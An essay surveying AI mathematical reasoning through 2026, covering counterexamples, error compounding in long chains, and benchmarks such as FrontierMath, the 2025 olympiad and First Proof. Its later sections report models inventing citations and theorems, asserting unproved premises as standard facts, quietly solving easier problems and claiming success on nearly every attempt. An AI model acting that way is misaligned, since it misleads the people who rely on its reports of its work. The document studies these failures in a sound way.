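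Many of the early counterexamples refuted only the wording. One answer to a conjecture in number theory was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another counterexample was a graph with one vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The model often then suggested an amendment that would save the conjecture, and the amended version was quite possibly what the mathematicians had meant. The instructions did ask the model to interpret conjectures in the spirit the authors intended. But papers often state their assumptions far from the conjecture, or leave them out because every reader in the subfield knows them.

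The proofs include easy cases too. For nine of them, a later preprint or a revision of the original had already settled the conjecture, although the models sometimes gave their own argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from published results. Recent papers quite often include conjectures that their authors did not try very hard to settle, so an attempt using a couple of dollars of computing can be the first serious one.

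The totals of 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs don't establish that the models are somewhat better at counterexamples, because the totals also depend on how many of the conjectures are false. If 250 of 1,000 conjectures are false and a solver settles one in ten of each kind, it produces 75 proofs and 25 counterexamples, though it is equally good at both. Similarly, the models may have found more counterexamples only because many hastily stated conjectures are false as written. Without the counterexamples that exploit loose wording, the two totals may well be about equal. By the third pass, proofs outnumbered counterexamples.

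The unresolved attempts are closer to Gowers's concern. They contained a median of five to eight statements with proofs and seemed close to a solution when read. Yet neither an attempt's length nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next pass would succeed, and at least one later attempt reported that a key inequality in an earlier one was false. These attempts closely resemble Gowers's five reductions without progress. Some of the partial work was useful, though, since seven of the eleven third-pass proofs built on it.

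### OpenAI's October results

OpenAI's release of 6 October is a much larger sample. Its model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the release covered 372 of them, many only in part. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, classify 78 of these results (21%) as counterexamples and the rest as general arguments. They count a disproof of a universal statement as a general argument if it gives no explicit object. Gowers might class some of these disproofs as counterexamples, but most of the general arguments would not change category.

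A share of 21% would suggest that models are especially good at finding counterexamples only if it were clearly higher than the share among results that people obtain. A large number of counterexamples would not be enough, because a system that solves more problems of every kind will also find more counterexamples, and *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) already calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. The October figure is still evidence against the idea that models succeed mainly by producing an object that someone can check, since nearly four in five of the results are something else.

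The pattern probably looked so convincing in August partly because counterexamples can be quick to check. Anyone could confirm the Jacobian counterexample within minutes, so it became famous at once, while a 200-page proof has to wait for its readers. Mathematicians had also been working mostly on the other side of these questions. As the article on Schneier on Security points out, the famous counterexamples refuted statements that people had been trying to prove. If nearly everyone works on one side of a question, easy results on the other side go unfound, and a model that tries both sides will find them. This pattern reflects human effort more than the models' abilities, and the advantage will probably shrink as the neglected counterexamples run out.

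### What survives of Gowers's argument

The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises some coverage for wrongly portraying Gowers as a sceptic. He called the August results extraordinarily impressive and expected the models to keep improving quickly. He also observed that the strongest theorems models had proved were mostly not on the level of their strongest counterexamples. That was out of date within two months. The October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part above 7/8. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread, and nobody had previously excluded them from a strip of any fixed width. This is a universal statement with a 199-page proof, and the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

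His remarks about definitions have held up better, and they matter to anyone who counts counterexamples. The same release contained a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues list it among the major results, and it is a universal statement, since it covers every possible algorithm. But mathematicians usually prove such results by constructing a translation from a problem already known to have no algorithmic solution, and most of the work is in finding the translation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is both a theorem about equations and an example of a flow that breaks down. Classifying such cases differently can change the share of counterexamples considerably.

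Gowers's explanation of how models search also fits much of the evidence, if it is applied to proofs as well as examples. In OpenConjecture, both the proofs and the counterexamples relied mainly on standard objects and known theorems. OpenAI's model produced results on fewer than one in ten of the October problems, as one would expect if it could search shallow trees but failed on deep ones.

It is harder to say whether the models still lack a sense of which approaches are promising. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. A typical OpenConjecture attempt took about 30,000, so the tokens behind one October result would be enough for about 30 to 700 such attempts. A search tree with ten branches at each choice has 1,000 paths after three choices. Either the trees were much shallower than mathematicians had supposed, or the model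 was dropping most of the bad branches early. The first explanation is surely right for some of the problems, but it is hard to believe for all 372. The hardest results don't help settle the question, because OpenAI said that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure, and that result may have used far more computing.

Gowers admits that his idea is difficult to test, since what looks like a model's deep thought may come from the literature. He suggests experiments with weaker models that have seen little of the literature. He also says that a proof as surprising as the one that settled the cap set problem in 2016 would convince him. That proof lowered the upper bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 3 to 2.756 with a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians rushed to find other uses for it.

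The zeta result meets part of this standard. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone could prove it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, and follow-up work began within days. The case for its method is weaker. According to Leech and colleagues, the proof includes a new sieve, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison work together.

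## Why errors build up in long chains of reasoning

Gowers's search trees are about finding an argument. A model that has found one still has to write it out, and one false step can ruin a proof even if the idea behind it is good. For several years, people often argued that LLMs were bound to fail at this because every model makes occasional mistakes and a long proof leaves room for many. Their reasoning starts from a short, correct calculation, but the assumptions it adds about errors are often false.

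### The calculation

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is then $p^n$.

| Each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 100-step proof correctly only a little more than one time in three. More generally, if each step is correct with probability $p$ and the error rate is $\varepsilon=1-p$, the probability that all $n$ steps are correct is $p^n$, which is never more than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this bound under the same assumption of independence. The expected number of mistakes is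 $\varepsilon n$, so a model that averages one mistake per proof gets at most 37% of its proofs right, whether they have 100 steps or 10,000. To do equally well on proofs ten times as long, a model needs a tenth of the error rate.

### Repairing steps and starting over

If the model still gets 99% of steps right on the first attempt but then rereads its work and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9%. Its chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected mistakes rises from 37% to 90%.

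The other remedy is to try again. With a success rate $q$ of 5% per attempt and $k=50$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-q)^k$, or about 92%. Achieving that rate in practice requires a perfect checker to pick out a correct attempt. If the checker also accepts one in ten of the wrong attempts, fifty attempts produce, on average, 2.5 correct proofs and 4.75 wrong proofs that pass, so nearly two thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong.

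Checking helps most when it happens along the way. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 500-step proof comes out right about once in 152 tries, or about 76,000 steps of writing. Suppose the proof splits into five lemmas (intermediate results) of 100 steps each, and a checker tests each lemma before the model moves on. Each lemma then takes 2.7 tries on average, and the whole proof takes about 1,400 steps. However, the model has to find the right five lemmas first, because it can't prove a false lemma however many times it tries.

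### Real errors are not independent

In a real chain, one mistake makes the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested models on tasks that required tracking a changing state, and found that they made an error 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. If a proof needs every step to be correct, this clustering helps slightly, because the same number of errors falls in fewer proofs. At these rates, a 30-step chain has no errors about 39% of the time, compared with 37% if errors occurred independently at the same overall rate. But errors also became more frequent later in a chain, so long chains fail more often than $p^n$ predicts.

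Some steps are also easier to get wrong than others. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of a text's tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became more predictable as the text grew. If so, a 1,000-token argument has only 50 to 100 places where it is likely to go wrong. They add that a model makes different errors in different samples, so a majority vote recovers much of the lost accuracy. Voting can't help that much on every problem, since it barely helped GPT-4o on the 2024 high school exam.

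*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn, allows a more direct test of whether each judgement carries its own independent risk of error. If it does, answers that judge more claims should fail more often. This did not happen in any of the 20 model configurations tested, once the analysis controlled for the structure of each problem. Most failures were still errors of judgement, but problem structure predicted them better than the number of claims did.

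Repeated attempts are also not independent in the way people often assume. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished, very hard problems with definite answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems across both. If every problem had the same one-in-eight chance, two runs should have solved about 11. The formula $1-(1-q)^k$, which gives the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, holds for a single problem with its own success rate $q$, but not when $q$ is an average over problems. Some problems have a $q$ near 1, and many others have a $q$ so close to 0 that even fifty attempts would probably fail. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, but only one of these had not been solved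 in any other run by any model.

### Multiplication, 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experimental case for the pessimistic view. It uses tasks whose steps can be counted exactly, such as multiplying whole numbers, solving logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products, plus carrying and adding. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT 55%, and accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew.

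To test whether the models had simply lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problem sizes it had seen but failed at larger ones, even when its training included the worked steps. They concluded that the models were matching patterns from training without learning the method. The wrong answers support this, because they were often partly right, and the correct parts could be found without a long calculation. For example, the last digit of $347\times658$ must be 6 because $7\times8=56$.

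They also proved a version of the $p^n$ result that allows for recovery. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a step turns a correct state into a wrong one, and let $c$ be the largest chance that a step turns a wrong state back into the correct one. The chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps satisfies

$$s_n\le(1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c,$$

and for long chains the bound settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues take $c$ to be tiny, because they count only lucky recoveries, and then the bound is close to 0. A model that goes back and corrects itself has a much larger $c$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $c$ at 9%, the bound is 90% at any length.

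The weak point in applying the theorem to later models is that the two results cover any system that is good but imperfect at individual steps. That includes people working with a pencil, who still multiply long numbers correctly because they check their work. Exact multiplication is also a poor stand-in for deduction in general, since a model that can run a program doesn't need to do it. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to train on more data or for longer, and that they couldn't look inside the models.

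### Grade-school problems, 2024

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) studied the same question using word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems that models may well have seen in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them, many of them small. They also made some problems longer by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer. In a separate test, they added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

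| Accuracy on | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions | 79% | 95% | 93% |
| One more clause | 68% | 94% | 95% |
| Two more clauses | 42% | 88% | 94% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22% | 63% | 77% |

In one of these questions, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, and five of those are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs try to reproduce steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

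The longer questions hurt the small model badly, as the calculation predicts, but they didn't hurt o1-preview, an early reasoning model. That result received much less attention than the drop from new numbers, which turned out to be weaker evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that one published template uses larger numbers than the original question. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, would get the template's three sums right with probabilities of about 95%, 94% and 92%, or 82% for all three. With smaller numbers, the combined figure is 87%. The gap is close to the model's whole drop on the benchmark, and it comes from arithmetic slips rather than misreading the problem. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only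 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not significant under their critics' assumptions, though they don't share those assumptions.

For some time nobody could properly test the effect of the irrelevant sentences, because Apple, where most of the team worked, never released those questions. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting sentences in the same style. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the full set, with drops about as large as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every sentence that a sensible reader might use in the calculation, such as a remark that officials later reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. On the 117 questions left, the drop was 0 to 2 percentage points, which is within the noise.

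So the test had largely measured how models handle ambiguous questions. I wouldn't dismiss the 2024 result entirely, though. The filter kept only 12% of the sentences, a second model would have kept 36%, and an LLM filter may tend to keep the distractions that LLMs easily ignore. The kiwi question also isn't ambiguous, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

### The olympiads of 2025

Contest proofs are longer than solutions to word problems, which end in a number, and graders read every step. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the proofs out of seven points. Seven models scored under 5% and together produced one perfect solution in 168 tries. The best model,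 a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 30%.

On the 2024 high school exam that asks only for a number, o1 had been right 74% of the time with one attempt. A stronger version, o1-pro, earned 3% of the points here. The olympiad is a harder contest, which accounts for part of the gap, but the way the models failed suggests that the grading of proofs accounts for some of it too:

- Leaps of logic were the most common error. o3-mini often skipped the crucial step by calling it "trivial".
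- Models checked a few small cases and declared the pattern general.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find anywhere.
- QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers solve Problem 5, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer.

The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. More attempts would have added little, because a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all four. The models were also poor judges of proofs. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and when Petrov and colleagues used LLMs as graders, some inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. A model that can't recognise a bad proof can't repair it or choose a better one from several attempts.

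Six problems are too few to rank similar models. The graders also knew which models had written the later batch of solutions, which included those of all four top-scoring models, and three of those four were released after the problems became public. These flaws probably inflate the best scores, so they don't explain the poor results of the early 2025 models. Petrov and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take substantial advances, but that forecast was soon out of date. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematician Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that they failed only the "brutal" sixth problem, which nearly all the human contestants also failed, and tied for 27th place with 46 of those contestants.

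### How the models got past the calculation

Vatter also uses a problem from a first course on proofs to show what had changed. The problem is to prove that any $n+1$ numbers chosen from 1 to $2n+1$ include two that are coprime, meaning they have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5 Instant, which answers without long reasoning, sorts the numbers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with $2n+1$ left over. Neighbouring numbers are coprime, so the proof would be finished if two of the chosen numbers always fell into the same pair. But there are $n+1$ groups for $n+1$ numbers, so each group may get exactly one. The model then either ignores the leftover number or claims that an odd number is always coprime to an even one, which is false for 9 and 6. Vatter never saw it finish correctly in dozens of tries. A correct proof leaves 1 by itself and pairs up {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on. Then either two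 chosen numbers are neighbours or one of them is 1, which is coprime to every number.

GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, usually starts with the same flawed proof. It then checks the proof, finds the gap, fails to fix it, and succeeds with a different approach after a couple of minutes. Vatter finds this alien, since a person would sense how close the first attempt was. In terms of the calculation, the model applies both remedies within one answer, because it catches the error and gets another attempt, although its first draft is no more reliable than before.

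Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning encourages this habit, because a model that finds and fixes a mistake earns the same reward as one that never made it. Tools also help, because a model that runs a program for a long calculation replaces hundreds of error-prone steps with one, although it still has to write a correct program. Nobody has cleanly measured how much each contributed to the progress between March and July 2025, and the medal-winning systems may also have used far more computing than the public models that Petrov and colleagues tested.

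### What still trips models in 2026

Overall scores don't show which part of the reasoning fails, so some newer studies, such as *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), change one variable at a time and keep the logical structure fixed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with 1 to 12 steps, each depending on the one before. All seven scored 0% at the two longest lengths. GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more. These results don't fit the paper's explanation that errors multiply across steps. An error rate of 5% per step would still leave 54% of 12-step problems correct, and independent errors produce a gradual decline, not a fall from 100% to 0% when one step is added. Something else must fail at a certain length, perhaps the model's ability to track which steps use which earlier results. Several of the models were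 old or small, so the drop at five steps is no guide to how the best current systems perform.

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on one of the simplest kinds of long deduction. The model is told which pairs of variables are equal and must work out whether two others are. For example, $a=b$, $b=c$ and $c=d$ imply $a=d$, and a computer program can follow such a chain to any length. Reasoning models made far fewer errors than ordinary ones, but still made some on larger instances. The paper treats this as refuting the idea that reasoning models have solved logical generalisation. The errors do show that these models are imperfect, but a second look or a short program can fix a low error rate on unchecked answers.

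*HyperLogic* (2026) is a set of hard logic problems in Chinese, with answers computed by running code. Seven recent models, some at the frontier in May 2026, scored between 45% and 78%, compared with 84% to 90% on the easier problems that the hard ones were developed from. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 often went over their work repeatedly, even on easy problems, and wrote out the complete answer several times. Rereading therefore helps only when the model can tell a mistake from a correct step, and otherwise uses tokens without fixing the error.

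In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can have ice cream" usually also means that an untidy room brings no ice cream, though that doesn't follow in formal logic. The models' mismatch with everyday reasoning is a fault in a conversational assistant but reassuring for mathematics, because a proof has to follow the textbook rules.

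### Right answers and right proofs

FrontierMath scores show how quickly models have improved. The benchmark's first three tiers run from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the AI news outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

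These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in all four tiers. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 of the original 48. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 of 41 problems solved. Some answers counted as failures earlier may have been correct ones that a faulty answer key marked wrong, but that explains only a small part of the rise from 5%.

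OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, which raises the suspicion of cheating. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

A more important limit is that a model submits only its final answer, which can be correct even when the reasoning is wrong. For example, cancelling the sixes in $16/64$ is an invalid step, but it gives the correct answer, $1/4$. Among the four-digit by two-digit products that the models of Dziri and colleagues got right, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. On FrontierMath a model can also run code, so it can compute small cases and extrapolate from a pattern, or assume a plausible statement that it can't prove. If the pattern or statement happens to be true, the answer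 gets full marks. In a proof the same shortcut gets no marks, as happened to the models at the 2025 olympiad.

GPT-6 Astra must usually have found the right method on Tier 4, because guessing would not produce 40 correct answers to 41 research-level problems. But a method can lead to the right number even when the argument for it has gaps, and a test that checks only the final answer will not detect them.

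Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use a test that does not allow this. Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, favouring the most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%). Most of the gap between 98% and 3% comes from the problems, since the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers, while nobody had solved any of these 68. The limits on each run also matter. Each benchmarked model gets one attempt per problem and 72 hours, and people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, 2026). The 3% therefore does not show how many problems a model would solve with fifty attempts at each.

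## How AI proofs of research-level statements fail

Lean rejects an invalid proof automatically, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and only a specialist can judge those reliably. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on proved but unpublished statements, recruits specialists to judge the systems' proofs. It ran three batches of ten problems in 2026, and the specialists' comments on the failed proofs are probably the most detailed record of how AI proofs of research-level statements go wrong.

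### The first batch

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch of *First Proof* questions in February. They took the ten questions from their own research, in fields as far apart as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra, and had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each. They put the proofs online in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime.

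Just before publication, the organisers gave the questions to two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Both questions were close to published work. Question 9 is a variant of a theorem that the question's author had published in 2024. For Question 10, the model's answer needed less computation than the one by the question's author, Tammy Kolda, but a quick search led her to a 2016 paper that contained the main idea and that the model hadn't cited.

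Others did better during the week. Outsiders who linked several public models to look for one another's mistakes solved one more question. OpenAI used an unreleased model and thought six of its ten answers were probably right. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that experts later accepted five of OpenAI's answers and, though not unanimously, six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. Each company solved some questions that the other missed, so together they at least partly solved as many as eight.

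None of these totals is firm, because nobody graded the first batch formally. The mathematicians who wrote the questions commented on the answers, and others discussed them on a message board. Some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. OpenAI wrote that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

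### The second batch

In June, the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on the second batch of ten problems, under rules set out in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and each system had 24 hours to attempt all ten without human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses from universities, which are programs that call a model many times, for instance to draft, criticise and revise a proof. Several other models had failed on all ten problems in 30-minute trials, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas.

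Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two specialists read each solution. "Minor revisions" meant that the mathematics was correct, or that a competent specialist could fix the error without anyone having to check the fix. "Major revisions" meant that the strategy might work but needed significant repair.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
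|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first two columns count as passes. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness passed on the same five problems, although the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed on six, but server errors kept it from completing one problem. Software faults corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its score is a poor measure of the underlying model's ability.

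On three problems the systems found arguments unlike the known one. Problem 5 is about whether a heat equation with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero can settle into more than one long-run distribution. The contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route that gave a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

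An answer to Problem 3 could pass without being complete. The problem concerns coins whose weights add up to 1, each landing heads independently with probability $p$. The total weight of the heads is $p$ on average, and the task is to find every $p$ for which the total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal coins, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two land heads, which has probability 0.352. ProofCouncil ruled out every $p$ between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that $1/k$ works for every positive whole number $k$, and so does a new family, $2/k$ with $k\ge 6$. The contributors had no complete answer either, but they had proved that all $p$ up to $10^{-46}$ work, using a connection to a conjecture in combinatorics that no system found.

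### Four patterns of failure

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the organisers' comments on the first batch into four patterns.

| Pattern | What the model does | Case from the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution | In Question 5, several runs cited lemmas that don't exist, and one made up an entire paper |
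| Premise smuggling | Asserts an unproved claim that the proof depends on as if it were a standard fact | In Question 1, a false claim about random fields |
| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier problem and presents it as the original | Question 3 asked for a random process with a given long-run distribution and forbade using the formula for that distribution to define the process. The model used a general recipe that needs the formula as input |
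| Local-to-global gap | Gets each local step right but never checks that the pieces fit together | Question 8 asked about smoothing a surface with flat faces. The model smoothed it near each corner, then assumed that the regions around corners and edges need not overlap, though every edge ends at a corner |

The editors' summaries of the second batch contain clear cases of the first three. In its attempted proof of Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. That paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On the same problem, the UCLA harness proved only a weaker statement that follows from standard facts. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro spent a long time on easy material, then gave only a vague paragraph about standard arguments for the decisive step.

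Other proofs assume an unproved premise and also give a false citation for it. On Problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas and credited them to published papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would amount to an open conjecture.

Some errors fit none of the four patterns. A proof for Question 7 used a false lemma about fixed points, which the question's author refuted with the map that shifts the number line by a constant distance. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. The patterns also leave out ordinary slips, which have a greater effect in longer proofs.

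### How a smuggled premise works

Question 1 concerns the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. The question is whether adding the same smooth function to every field changes which events have probability zero. Shifting a bell curve sideways does not, because it changes probabilities without making any impossible event possible, but shifting a random number between 0 and 1 does, because after a shift by 0.5 the number can be 1.2, which was impossible before.

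Banerjee and Bhattacharjee gave the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model. In one run it stated that the $\Phi^4_3$ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a simpler random field, meaning that the two assign probability zero to the same events. It called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." A yes answer follows easily from that claim because the free field is equivalent to its own shifted version, so anything equivalent to the free field must also be equivalent to its own shifted version.

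The deduction is valid, but it relies on the false premise that the two measures are equivalent in three dimensions. Martin Hairer, the mathematician who posed the question, explains that they are equivalent in two dimensions, but that in three dimensions some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The two-dimensional case makes the premise plausible. The correct answer to Question 1 is no. Hairer had seen the same false premise in the organisers' own tests, so the error is not just a weakness of a small model.

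A citation check can't catch a smuggled premise, because the proof asserts it without a citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee ran a checker on eight proofs of Questions 1, 2 and 5, and it extracted 22 citations. The checker matched 16 to actual papers and could not decide about the other six. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed no fabrication, but when they read the proofs, they found at least one smuggled premise in every one. Giving a model access to the literature is a common proposal for stopping invented citations, but it doesn't prevent the model from asserting something without citing anything.

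They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and has a second model check whether the proof depends on the claim without supporting it. All five of the tool's confirmed flags were correct, but it caught only four of the eight proofs. It missed those that relied on an unsupported claim without using such a phrase. One of these applied a real theorem about an integral to a twisted version of that integral, although the question was specifically about the twist.

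The sample is tiny, with eight proofs from one model on three questions, chosen because the organisers' comments already pointed to fabrication or smuggling there. All eight proofs were wrong, so the audit can't show how often correct proofs contain similar phrases. No specialist in the three fields confirmed Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's reading of the proofs, and they acknowledge that smuggling may have dominated because of the model or the questions. The four patterns are useful names for errors, but the study doesn't establish how common each one is.

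Judging from the second batch, citation checks seem to be more useful on proofs by stronger systems, provided that the checker reads the cited paper. Reading the cited papers would have exposed the missing lemmas in Problem 3 and the nonexistent theorem in Problem 4. Catching a real theorem quoted in too strong a form takes more care. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5 cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. For example, a function that is 0 except at a single point is 0 almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of Problem 5 lay in the exceptions that the solution ignored.

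### Millennium-Bench and the third batch

Similar failures occurred on Millennium-Bench, a set of research-level problems in nine areas of mathematics and mathematical physics. *Where Deduction Breaks Down*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports 100 runs per problem with five frontier models, which its abstract does not name. The best result was 24% at the first attempt and 39% within three attempts. If the chance of success had been 24% on every problem, the three-attempt figure would have been 56%, so the successes were concentrated on the easier problems, as they were on FrontierMath.

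The failures included invented theorems with author names and theorem numbers. In what the paper calls "framework hallucination", a model makes up a theory that doesn't apply to the problem, then reasons coherently within that theory. Similarly, on Problem 10 of First Proof's second batch, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper older than the concept.

*Where Deduction Breaks Down* concludes that these failures reflect fundamental limitations in how models deduce. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a pass rate, especially for models that probably date from between the olympiad medals of July 2025 and early 2026. The nearest evidence about later models comes from the third batch of First Proof (2026), which tested five systems in October on a different set of ten problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. A solution counted as correct if its average referee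 score was at least 0.5.

| System | Main base model | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, queried directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. Running OpenAI's model on its own cost $36 for all ten, compared with $117 for its predecessor in June. MerLean did worse than the model it was built around, so a harness can also make results worse. Humanize used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and each of its solutions contained major errors. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Anyone arguing that current models can't carry out research-level deduction would still have to explain a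 score of nine out of ten.

### Copied arguments and missing credit

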